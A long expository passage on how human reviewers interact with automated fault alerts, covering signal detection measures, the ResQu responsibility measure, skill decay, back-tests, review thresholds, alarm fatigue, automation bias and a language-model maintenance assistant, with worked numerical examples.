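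In the 10,000-check example, suppose an inspector with a d′ of 1 works with the machine whose d′ is 3. With perfectly placed cutoffs, the inspector would prevent about three of the 667 false alarms and almost no missed faults. If the gap between the cutoffs is half what it should be, false alarms rise to about 850 and missed faults rise from 1.3 to 1.7. The possible harm from adding this inspector is therefore much larger than the possible benefit. Experiments are needed to show whether real people come close to the limit.

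### How much of the decision is the person's

A pair's joint d′ does not show who determines its decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of the person's causal share:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the machine's verdict. H(X) is the entropy of the actions, a measure of how unpredictable they are:

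H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X|Y) is the unpredictability that remains once the machine's verdict is known. The score is 0 if the person always follows the machine, because no unpredictability remains, and 1 if the person's actions are unrelated to the verdict. The confirmer who passes 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones has a score of about 0.53, while a confirmer who passes everything has a score of 0.

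Douer and Meyer developed the measure with autonomous weapons in mind, because governments often promise to keep a human in the loop. They calculated scores for people who make the best possible use of the machine's information. In their main example, the score falls below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, and it is close to zero when the machine's d′ is more than three times the person's. Such a person may have full authority to refuse but have little effect on what happens. In the extreme case, an operator in a closed room authorises a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

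A difference in thresholds can increase the person's share. If the machine's d′ is three times the person's but its threshold is based on a very different weighting of false alarms and misses, its verdict is less useful to the person, and the best score rises to between 40% and 50%. The theoretical score is the same whether the person must approve an action or may veto it, because the model assumes that the person always makes a decision.

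Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students. The students acted as quality inspectors and judged whether an item was defective from the height of a rectangle, while a red or green light showed the machine's classification. Forty per cent of the items were defective. The experimenters set each student's d′ to either 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. Each student completed 100 trials with a machine whose d′ was 1 and 100 with a machine whose d′ was 2.3.

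| Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Measured joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The weaker students should have relied almost entirely on the better machine, but they based almost half of the decision on their own judgment. Their joint d′ was 2.0, below the machine's 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the machine's light.

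A second experiment gave 30 other students a d′ of 1 and a machine with a d′ of 2.3. When the machine's threshold suited the students' payoffs, the measured human share was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. When the machine used a much lower threshold and flagged about two-thirds of the good items, the share rose to 85%, against a prediction of 73%. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. The model therefore ranked the conditions very well, but it greatly underestimated the human share when the person's d′ was low and the machine's was high.

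A useful contribution and a harmful one can also get the same score on this measure. Suppose a reviewer passed 12% of alerts at random, the same share as the confirmer in the 10,000-check example. The reviewer would also score 0.53, but staff would act on only about two of the 20 faults, along with 81 false alarms. A regulator who required a minimum score could end up rewarding people for overruling a good machine.

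The experiments used a simple task with immediate feedback, and most of the students were studying engineering. The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot determine a person's share of responsibility for one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds a retrospective measure for repeated interactions and two for a single past event.

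### Keeping enough skill for when the machine fails

All these calculations treat the person's d′ as fixed, although a person who relies on a machine may get less practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much practice and training to pay for. Their model assumes that a person's and a machine's evidence add up in units of d′²:

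joint d′² = untrained person's d′² + contribution of skill + contribution of the machine

Extra staff skill contributes little while a good machine is working. Suppose staff without the machine detect 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Adding 1 to their d′² raises detection to 61%. With the best machine in Gan and Gan's example, the same improvement raises detection only from 99.6% to 99.7%. An organisation that weighs the cost of training against the harm from errors will therefore maintain less staff skill as its machine improves. It may do so even if it bears all the harm and foresees that the machine will sometimes fail.

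Gan and Gan simulated this choice for three machines, each of which failed after a long period of normal service.

| Machine | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

An organisation with the best machine has the weakest staff when the machine breaks down, although retraining closes most of the gap. Averaged over normal service and breakdowns, it still misses fewer errors than an organisation with the least informative machine (8.8% against 15.0%), but it misses more during breakdowns (41.3% against 23.0%). Minimising average costs therefore does not ensure a minimum level of detection during every breakdown. With the best machine, guaranteeing 50% detection raises the organisation's costs by about 15%.

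The organisation also has to hold enough skill to last until new training takes effect. If a share q of the skill survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the starting level must be:

required starting skill = required skill / q^(L−1)

If 90% of skill survives each period and the delay is four periods, the organisation must start with 1.372 times the skill it needs. It can start with less if trained staff are due to arrive during the delay. It can also accept more false alarms while the machine is down. In the simulation with the best machine, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of the breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%.

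Gan and Gan chose these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from a real organisation. Their central result also depends on the machine being a substitute for human skill. A tool that makes expert judgement more valuable could have the opposite effect. In the closest evidence they cite, an observational study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. Lost skill could explain the decline, but so could changes in patients or effort.

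Some industries already require regular practice. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to the role. Gan and Gan propose basing such minimums on how well staff detect errors when tested without the machine. These tests need many cases, because even with 100 faulty and 100 sound examples, the estimate of d′ in their illustration has a standard error of about 0.25, which is too large to detect the skill lost in one period.

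The reviewer's skill is a useful backup only once someone knows that the machine has failed. Under serial confirmation, a detector that has lost sensitivity sends the reviewer fewer alerts, just as it would if the fleet had become healthier. Gan and Gan therefore also recommend regularly testing the machine on new cases, including deliberately planted errors.

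## Tests on recorded data and in simulation

The calculations so far used invented detectors and reviewers. In a back-test, engineers run a real detector over stored sensor data from machines whose later history they know, and count how often its alerts match that history. This puts nobody at risk, and they can repeat it with as many thresholds as they like. But stored data can't show how a person would respond to the new alerts, so most studies of this kind either leave the reviewer out or assume the reviewer's accuracy.

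### Replaying known failures

Camerini, Coppotelli and Bendisch's 2018 back-test, *Fault detection in operating helicopter drivetrain components*, used about 2,130 flight hours of vibration data from one H135 helicopter in normal service. One gear in its main gearbox developed micro-pitting, which is fine wear of the tooth surface. An inspection after 1,600 hours found 16 mm² of damage, which the inspectors judged safe. By 2,130 hours the damage had reached 34 mm², and the operator replaced the part.

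The detector combined two condition indicators, one for the strength of the vibration and one for how spiky it was. It learnt which combinations were normal from 80 readings taken while the gear was healthy, and it scored other readings by how far they departed from those combinations. The test covered all 4,680 possible training sets of 80 consecutive readings.

The study compared detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty reading scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area is 0.5 for a detector no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. When readings from 1,150 hours onwards counted as faulty, the combined detector's area was on average 0.117 larger than that of the better single indicator. The combined detector did worse than that indicator with fewer than 1% of the training sets. A rival method that assumed normal distributions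 improved on the indicator by only 0.042 on average and did worse than it with 16% of the training sets.

Camerini and colleagues did not set an alert threshold, so the study has no single hit rate or false-alarm rate. The area under the ROC curve is a poor substitute because it includes performance at false-alarm rates of 20% or 50%, which no operator would accept. The early results also rest on an assumption about the gear's condition, since nobody inspected it before 1,600 hours. All the readings in the test, however many there were, came from one damaged gear.

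The CAA's *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012), based on work by GE Aviation, examined three past failures: a tail-rotor blade on a Canadian Forces Bell 412, a pitch change spider (which alters the angle of the blades) on a Super Puma, and a flapping hinge retainer on another Super Puma. GE's models gave readings a fitness score, which falls as vibration departs from the normal pattern, and ranked aircraft by their scores. The ranking is a useful check on false alarms because, if a failing helicopter ranked fifth, any threshold that flagged it would also flag the four above it.

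Three failures are too few to give a useful hit rate, because even a detector that caught all three could have a true rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. GE also tried many models, using different vibration frequencies, directions and combinations. When analysts already know which aircraft failed, one of many models may pick them out by luck, so a fair test would choose the model before looking at the failures. The study also compared alerts with maintenance records from other helicopters, but a repair soon after an alert does not prove that the part was faulty.

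### From the benchmark to the fleet

Simulated data can supply many more failures. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) used a NASA benchmark in which software simulates jet engines wearing out. Its model uses readings from 12 of the benchmark's 21 sensors to predict how many operating cycles an engine has left. In a test on 100 engines, it raised an alert when it predicted 30 cycles or fewer. The second column below shows what the same hit rate of 96% and false-alarm rate of 4% would give in a fleet where 0.2% of items are faulty.

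| | Benchmark | Fleet with few faults |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 100 | 10,000 |
| Faulty items | 25 | 20 |
| Hits | 24 | 19.2 |
| Missed faults | 1 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 3 | 399 |
| Correctly left alone | 72 | 9,581 |
| Predictive value | 89% | about 5% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the benchmark's predictive value is higher because a quarter of its engines were close to failure. In the fleet, mechanics would open about 22 items for each fault they found. If the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, its d′ is about 3.5. Raising the threshold until half the fleet's alerts were correct would then lower the hit rate from 96% to about 70%.

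The 4% is uncertain because it rests on three false alarms among 75 engines. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 11%, so the fleet's predictive value could be anywhere from 19% down to 2%. The benchmark also has no truly healthy engines, since all of them are wearing out. It counts an alarm as false if the engine has more than 30 cycles left, and it does not test how the model would respond to a loose sensor or a recent repair on a sound engine.

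Sharma also reports that changing the threshold to 20 cycles eliminates missed engines but raises the false-alarm rate. If the same 25 engines still counted as needing maintenance, a stricter alert could not miss fewer of them. The definition of a faulty engine must therefore have changed with the threshold, so the two results are not points on one ROC curve.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

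In two-threshold routing, a person reviews only the doubtful cases. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, choose the thresholds that give the best performance for a fixed number of reviews. Their detector gives each case a probability p of being positive, which here would mean faulty. They assume that these probabilities are accurate and that reviewers never make mistakes.

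If the aim is to minimize errors, and false alarms and missed failures count equally, an automatic decision has an error risk of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Review removes that risk, so the best cases to review are those with p closest to 50%. Each further review prevents fewer errors than the last, because the remaining cases are clearer.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases and measured performance by the F1 score, which combines predictive value and hit rate and equals 1 when both are perfect. When half the cases were positive, reviewing 20% of all cases gave an F1 of about 0.93. The same simulated scores give about 0.88 without review, so reviewing the first 20% of cases adds about 0.05. Reviewing the remaining 80% can add only about 0.07 more.

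They also applied the method to real scores from software that matches database records, and obtained an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of cases reviewed. But nobody had established which matches were correct, so they calculated the F1 by assuming that the software's probabilities were right. The F1 is therefore not evidence that those probabilities were right.

For rare and dangerous faults, the best review band is far from 50%. Suppose a missed fault is as bad as K false alarms and each review costs as much as r false alarms. With a perfect reviewer, the thresholds are:

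lower threshold = r / K

upper threshold = 1 − r

If K is 500 and r is a twentieth, a person should review every component with a fault probability between 0.01% and 95%. Now suppose the reviewer passes a share h of faulty components and a share f of healthy ones:

lower threshold = (r + f) / (hK + f)

upper threshold = (1 − f − r) / [(1 − f) + (1 − h)K]

For a reviewer who confirms alerts for 90% of faulty components and 10% of healthy ones, the band shrinks to fault probabilities between 0.03% and 1.7%. Above 1.7%, staff should act without asking the reviewer, because wrongly dismissing a tenth of the real faults would do more harm than the extra false alarms. Assuming a perfect reviewer raises the upper threshold from 1.7% to 95%, so an operator who used the higher figure would send likely faults to someone who sometimes dismisses them.

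### When there are more alerts than reviewers

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates a security team with limited time to review alerts. Three detectors monitor a network, its computers and its industrial control equipment, and any one of them can raise an alert. The simulation assumes that reviewers confirm 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alerts, however many alerts arrive. The system acts automatically on any alert that nobody has time to review.

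If s is the share of alerts reviewed, the results follow from two formulas:

final detection = 0.984 × (0.90s + 1 − s)

final false-alarm rate = 0.143 × (0.05s + 1 − s)

The figures 0.984 and 0.143 are the simulated rates before review. The table converts the results into counts for 10,000 events, of which 200 are attacks.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection | False-alarm rate | Attacks stopped | False alarms acted on |
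|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 194 | about 1,235 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 192 | about 1,070 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 177 | about 70 |

Full review removes most of the false alarms but lets through 17 more attacks than reviewing 12% of alerts. In the formulas used by Aljumaily and colleagues, false alarms and missed attacks both change in a straight line with s, so if each kind of error does a fixed amount of harm, the best choice is always to review either every alert or none. The formulas therefore do not support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere in between. Leaving aside the effort of reviewing, full review is better than none only if a missed attack is less than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm. A compromise could become best if reviewers grew less accurate under a heavy workload or saw the most doubtful alerts first, but the simulation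 assumes constant accuracy and picks alerts at random.

The results also depend heavily on what happens to an unreviewed alert. On a helicopter, an alert that nobody reads usually leads to no action. If unreviewed attack alerts were handled the same way, a team that could review only 12% of the alerts would stop about 21 of the 200 attacks instead of 194. A shortage of reviewers therefore causes missed faults on a helicopter, but false alarms in a system that acts on unreviewed alerts.

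### Teaching the detector

A reviewer's verdicts can also improve the detector. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested this on photographs of manufactured products. Their detector stores numerical descriptions of small patches from images of good items. It scores a new image by how much the image's strangest patch differs from the most similar stored patches. When an expert marks an alert as false, the detector adds patches from that image to its store of normal examples.

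When the detector started with ten good images per product, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector trained on the full set. Performance improved significantly for 12 of the 15 product types, and none got significantly worse. These results come from images that the correction process had never used. Testing on the corrected images would have inflated the results, because the detector had stored parts of them as normal.

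Instead of asking an expert, the software simulated perfect feedback from the dataset's labels. It also supplied defects that the detector had missed, which a factory would find only by checking unflagged items. This mattered little, because the entire gain came from correcting false alarms. Assuming perfect verdicts is a more serious problem, because if an expert dismissed a real defect, the software would store it as normal. A filter that admits only unfamiliar patches would not prevent this, since a defect's patches are likely to be unfamiliar.

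Feedback can instead be used to adjust the threshold. Abbas and colleagues cite work by Vishwakarma and colleagues that does this with human verdicts on flagged cases while guaranteeing a limit on the false-alarm rate. When faults are rare, verdicts on alerts are enough to estimate this rate, because nearly every monitored item is healthy and the reviewers see all the false alarms. However, the guarantee depends on accurate verdicts, and it doesn't limit missed faults, since a threshold too high to trigger any alerts would satisfy it.

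An expert can also explain why an alert is wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (2022) describes software that predicts computer problems and accepts decision rules from experts as well as labels for individual cases. For example, an engineer might specify that high temperatures during a scheduled backup do not justify an alert. One such rule covers many future cases, whether or not it is correct. A rule that adds alerts could reveal faults the detector has never flagged. The developers tested the approach in a simulator and also deployed it on thousands of real workstations at dozens of companies. The deployment is evidence that the method can operate at that scale, but not that the experts' rules reduce missed faults.

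### A language model that reads old maintenance notes

Maintenance records often explain past alerts in ordinary language, which conventional detectors can't easily use. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues built an assistant called MindRAG to use such notes from a paper machine (*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, 2025). They report that analysts in the process industry find fewer than 20% of existing alarms informative, and that cable and sensor faults often cause the rest.

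For each new vibration recording, the software finds the five most similar recordings from other parts of the machine and the notes analysts wrote about them. A language model reads these notes and decides whether to raise an alarm or wait for more data. In the main test, it worked through up to 50 days of recordings that preceded a known note, then gave a diagnosis.

A second language model compared each diagnosis with the analyst's note. It marked 92 of 130 (71%) as correct, but 20 of those were only partly correct, usually because the assistant had named more than one possible fault. Counting those 20 as wrong lowers the figure to 55%. A simpler program that counted keywords in the retrieved notes reached 36%, so the assistant extracted more from the notes than keyword counting did.

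A real analyst helped check ten of the diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic grader on at least one. The note for that case recorded a replacement, so the grader marked the assistant wrong for finding no critical fault. The analyst knew the replacement was routine and considered the assistant right. Notes record what staff did, which may not reflect the machine's condition.

To test for false alarms, Löwenmark and colleagues gave the assistant 20 sets of recordings made just after a part had been replaced. It raised one false alarm. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The main test included only periods that ended in a note, so it could not reveal faults the analysts had overlooked. The assistant could also retrieve recordings made at later dates than the one being tested, which would be impossible in live use.

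The analyst thought the assistant would be a valuable addition to existing systems. But the study did not compare analysts with and without it, so the accuracy figures apply only to the software.

### Retraining on verdicts that nobody checked

Once such a system is in service, its record of confirmed and dismissed alerts is the obvious source of new training data. If staff inspect only confirmed alerts, a program that treats every other case as healthy will learn which faults people confirm and will count the faults they dismiss as normal operation.

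Suppose 100 alerts share a vibration pattern, and 10 of them come from real faults. The reviewer passes 5 of the real alerts and 9 of the false ones. Mechanics open those 14 components and find 5 faults. If the 86 dismissed alerts are recorded as false, the training data put the chance of a fault with this pattern at 5%, when it is really 10%. If the software raises an alert only when the estimated chance is above 7%, it will stop flagging the pattern after retraining, and staff will miss all 10 faults in the next 100 such cases instead of 5. Because nobody inspects unflagged components, later records are unlikely to correct the mistake.

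The operator may well see the change as an improvement, since 90 false alerts have disappeared. A back-test on the same records would not reveal the problem either, because every confirmed fault in the old data began as an alert. The old detector therefore appears to have a hit rate of 100%, however many faults it missed.

An assistant that looks up old notes can repeat a mistake without being retrained. If an analyst once blamed a loose cable for the first signs of a bearing fault, the assistant may find that note when it checks a similar recording and reach the same conclusion.

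Operators can reduce the bias by inspecting a random sample of dismissed alerts and giving the results extra weight. In the example, the reviewer dismissed 86 alerts, 5 of which were real. If mechanics check a random tenth of the 86 and count each fault they find as ten, their estimate of the number of real faults will be right on average. But they will find only about one fault in every two samples, so the estimate becomes reliable only after many rounds of sampling. Operators also need to sample unflagged components, in far larger numbers.

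## Experiments on how people respond to alerts

In the calculations and back-tests so far, the reviewer's accuracy was fixed. Real reviewers adjust to the machine they work with. For example, an engineer whose last thirty alerts were all false may check the next one less carefully. Laboratory experiments can measure this adjustment because the experimenter controls when a fault is present and how often the alerts are right.

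### Compliance and reliance

In 2001, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways a person can depend on an alerting machine. Compliance is the tendency to act when the machine raises an alert, and reliance is the tendency to do nothing when it is silent. For example, a control-room operator who investigates every alarm immediately is highly compliant, while one who never looks at the gauges between alarms relies heavily on the system.

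Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, derive what a person with no other information should do. If only errors carry a cost, it pays to act on an alert when:

predictive value × cost of a missed fault > (1 − predictive value) × cost of a false alarm

In the earlier example, the machine flags 18.7 faulty components and 667 healthy ones at the midpoint threshold. Acting on its alerts is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. When the machine doesn't flag a component, the decision depends on the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged items that are healthy. Only 1.3 of more than 9,300 unflagged components are faulty, so opening them would be worthwhile only if a missed fault were more than about 7,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

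False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because they make an alert less likely to be correct, and missed failures should mainly reduce reliance, because they make silence less reassuring. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether the two effects are separate in *On the independence of compliance and reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students performed a tracking task while an automatic aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid that missed failures seemed to reduce only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more. This may be because people who stop believing the alerts start checking the raw readings themselves, even when the machine is silent.

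This imbalance is worse when faults are rare, because people seldom find out about misses. Suppose a detector misses 20% of faults and flags 20% of healthy items. If half the items are faulty, as in many experiments, one unflagged item in five has a fault, and participants soon notice. At a base rate of 0.2%, only about one unflagged item in 2,000 has a fault. Staff would see false alarms every day but might go for years without seeing a miss. Serial confirmation also builds in reliance, because nobody examines the unflagged items. The reviewer's attitude therefore mostly affects compliance.

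### Crying wolf

Psychologists call the loss of compliance after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, a term taken from a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz. Botzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and others in which people responded more slowly and less often to alerts with a low predictive value.

In the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues reported that most people answer alerts about as often as the alerts are true, a pattern known as probability matching. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, mention an earlier study in which 10% of participants instead answered either every alert or none. These participants said that this strategy left them the most attention for their main task.

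Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. If 75% of alerts are true and both errors are equally bad, a person who answers every alert is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The loss is far greater when faults are rare and dangerous. In the 10,000-check example, where about 3% of alerts are true, a reviewer who confirmed a random 3% of them would miss, on average, more than 19 of the 20 faults.

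Telling people the predictive value of alarms might help. According to Botzer and colleagues, Papastavrou and Lehto expected operators who know this value to comply more, because they would not conclude from frequent false alarms that the system had broken down. Bliss found that people who knew the predictive value of a reliable but imperfect system were less likely to answer every alarm. Both could be true if knowing the value corrects expectations that are too low in the first case and too high in the second.

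In the first experiment by Botzer and colleagues, 72 engineering students decided whether to produce or discard items, using only a red or green light. They set the light's threshold themselves and could change it after every ten items. All knew the fault rate and the payoffs. One group also saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each setting, and another saw the predictive values. No group found the best thresholds, but the group with the predictive values came closest. The paper also reviews experiments by Meyer and others in which people changed their own cutoffs in the right direction when the machine gave an alert, but too little.

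A false alarm that comes first can slow people's response to the next true alert. Weibull and colleagues asked 80 drivers, with an average age of 53, to drive for about half an hour in a simulator. Each received three alerts, one of them false, asking them to make way for an emergency vehicle. At their first true alert, drivers who had already had a false one delayed the ambulance by an average of 8.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for those who had not. By the third alert, when everyone had received one true and one false alert, the averages were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, and the order no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that people respond to the machine's record so far, although three alerts are too few to reveal a lasting habit.

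### When drivers tolerate false alarms, and when they do not

Other driving experiments have found much less harm from false alarms. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite two studies of collision warnings in which compliance changed little when the false-alarm rate varied. In several other simulator studies, drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even when more than 20% of the warnings were false. One study even found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learnt to ignore an oversensitive system coped better when it failed to warn them of a real danger.

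Song and Wolfe's own results suggest the opposite. Their participants watched dashcam videos lasting one to five seconds and looked for hazards that would need an immediate response. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and 46 drivers reported which side it was on. Three beeps announced the hazard in 80% of the videos, so alerts were sometimes missing but never false. Drivers responded faster with beeps than without them, by about 400 milliseconds when the beeps came half a second before the hazard. As the distinction between compliance and reliance predicts, people still used the alerts they got even though others were missing. Some of the gain may only reflect people pressing a key sooner, since they knew a hazard was always coming.

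In the second experiment, 48 new drivers had to say whether each video contained a hazard, and half the videos did not. For half of the drivers, 80 of the 100 beeps were right. For the rest, only 50% were right, so ignoring them was sensible. The beeps did not make drivers in either group faster or more accurate at detecting hazards. Song and Wolfe's statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

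False alarms may not be the only reason. Participants were already about 93% accurate at locating hazards, which left little room for improvement, and hazards were less frequent than in the first experiment. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session. The earlier studies that found stable compliance had eight or fewer, while their own experiment had at least 20.

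They also point out that drivers distinguish false alarms from unnecessary ones. A driver warned about a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement can see why the system reacted, and such warnings reduce compliance less than warnings with no visible cause. Reviewers might be similarly tolerant of unnecessary alerts from maintenance software if it showed them what triggered each alert.

### People miss what they rarely see

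Reviewers can also miss faults because faults are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a leading explanation for this low-prevalence effect, which is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before reporting one.

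Demanding more evidence is sometimes right. Under the cost rule, if the base rate falls from 50% to 1% and the costs stay the same, the required likelihood ratio should become 99 times higher. That suits someone who considers false alarms and misses equally bad, but a person looking for cancer or a cracked gear should give much more weight to misses. Stopping the search early is a separate problem because it leaves the person with less evidence.

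Alerts reduce the problem but don't remove it, because faults are still rare among flagged components. In the 10,000-check example, about 3% of flagged components are faulty, compared with 0.2% of components overall.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested ways to counter the effect. Participants without medical training examined 500 breast X-rays, 20 of which had a cancer image added. After each block of images, the researchers falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than people who had no feedback, but they raised more false alarms. Both differences were large, at 1.6 and 1.3 standard deviations. Their ability to tell X-rays with cancer from those without did not change significantly, so the feedback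 mainly changed their threshold for reporting cancer. False praise had no detectable effect.

In a second experiment, participants heard that they were doing badly on both false alarms and misses. False alarms rose again, but misses did not fall significantly. Criticising reviewers for both kinds of error at once may therefore be worse than saying nothing.

Attempts to motivate people had mixed effects. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses when people looked for a letter T among Ls, but not when they looked for cancers. Reading a passage about the lives at stake reduced missed cancers by 0.9 standard deviations, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Professionals who already know the stakes may also gain less.

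An employer could hardly keep giving inspectors false feedback on their results. Kunar and colleagues cite a more practical method from Wolfe and others, who inserted a run of images with many targets into the search and gave accurate feedback on them. This also reduced misses on the rare targets.

### Automation bias and the timing of the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine instead of one's own judgement, even when a proper check would have shown that the machine was wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alert (too much compliance) or to overlook a fault because the machine gave no alert (too much reliance).

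Experiments can easily overstate how much bias contributes to the faults people miss when the machine gives no alert. Even a reviewer who uses the machine perfectly will miss more faults in that case, because the absence of an alert is evidence that the item is healthy. To establish bias, an experimenter has to show that people rely on the machine more than its accuracy justifies.

Kunar's 2022 experiments tested whether the timing of the software's marks affects how people use them. In each condition, students searched 1,000 breast X-rays, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software put a red box around the cancer in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20, and marked nothing in the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images, so only about one box in five surrounded a cancer.

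In the automatic condition, the boxes appeared with the image. In the on-request condition, students first gave their own answer and could then ask to see the software's result. A second experiment compared the automatic condition with one in which students answered first and then always saw the result.

| Experiment | When the software's result appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
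| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| First | Afterwards, on request | 32% | 17% |
| Second | With the image | 29% | no significant difference |
| Second | Afterwards, always | 21% | no significant difference |

Students asked for the software's result on only 34% of images. They did not ask significantly more often when a cancer was present, so they were not using the software where they most needed it. If a company makes its detector optional, staff may mostly work without it.

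Showing the result afterwards every time gave the fewest misses, but this advantage came mainly from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, students missed 11% of cancers if they saw it afterwards and 6% if they saw it at once, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. They spent only about half a second on the second look, which suggests that they did not search again. Kunar thinks it more likely that the box persuaded them that they had missed something.

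The students did not have to say where the cancer was, so such an answer counted as correct even if they were looking at healthy tissue. In maintenance, the equivalent could be opening a healthy bearing in a gearbox where another is damaged.

### Alarm floods in a simulated control room

A control-room operator has to find the cause of an alarm and correct it, often while other alarms are sounding. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the analysis covered 87 of the 92 participants.

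Each participant belonged to one of four groups. The first had an ordinary alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all of this and an AI system that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the steps for recovery. Everyone dealt with two faults in the tank section and a harder scenario, in which a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms and they had for 18 minutes to keep the reactor from overheating.

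The simulator recorded how quickly participants took manual control, how many alarms they acknowledged or silenced, which displays they opened, and whether the plant recovered. Filtering the alarms did not significantly change the error rate in the two easier scenarios. During the alarm flood, the group with filtering made fewer errors than the group without it (p = 0.034) and kept the temperature under control for longer. But Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would be likely to reach the usual 5% significance level by chance.

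In the two easier scenarios, which participants could already manage without the AI system, it made them faster and the plant set off fewer alarms. It did not significantly reduce the error rate in any scenario. During the flood, its only significant effect was that participants acknowledged more alarms.

Amazu and colleagues also wanted to predict from an operator's behaviour whether the response would succeed, so that a supervisor could step in. They used logistic regression and a Bayesian network, which estimate the probability of an outcome from several measurements. During the flood, the group with filtered alarms acknowledged more alarms and made fewer errors. The group with the AI system also did better in the first scenario, but it acknowledged fewer alarms because early action had prevented many of them. These comparisons suggest that a supervisor can predict little from a count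 of acknowledged alarms without also knowing how many alarms there were and what caused them.

Every scenario contained a real fault, so the study could show whether people responded well to true alarms, but not whether they would shut down a healthy plant by mistake.

### Alerts that show how sure the machine is

An ordinary alert doesn't show whether a reading was just over the threshold or far above it. A graded alert, also called a likelihood alert, sorts readings into levels by how likely a fault is. In the 10,000-check example, a designer could split the alerts at 2.5 standard deviations.

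| Alert level | Faulty components | Healthy components | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (above 2.5) | 13.8 | 62 | 18% |
| Weak (1.5 to 2.5) | 4.9 | 605 | 0.8% |

With two alert levels, reviewers can see that a strong alert is more than 20 times as likely to be right as a weak one. This could help them keep complying with strong alerts, since most false alarms would carry the weaker label. It could also encourage them to ignore weak alerts, which include about a quarter of the faults the machine flagged.

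Song and Wolfe cite two driving studies of graded warnings. In one, drivers made fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings with a graded system than with a single-level one, and they trusted the graded system more. In the other, three warning levels kept drivers' visual attention on the task better than two, but the study had no single-level system for comparison. In both studies, distracted drivers followed a car that braked.

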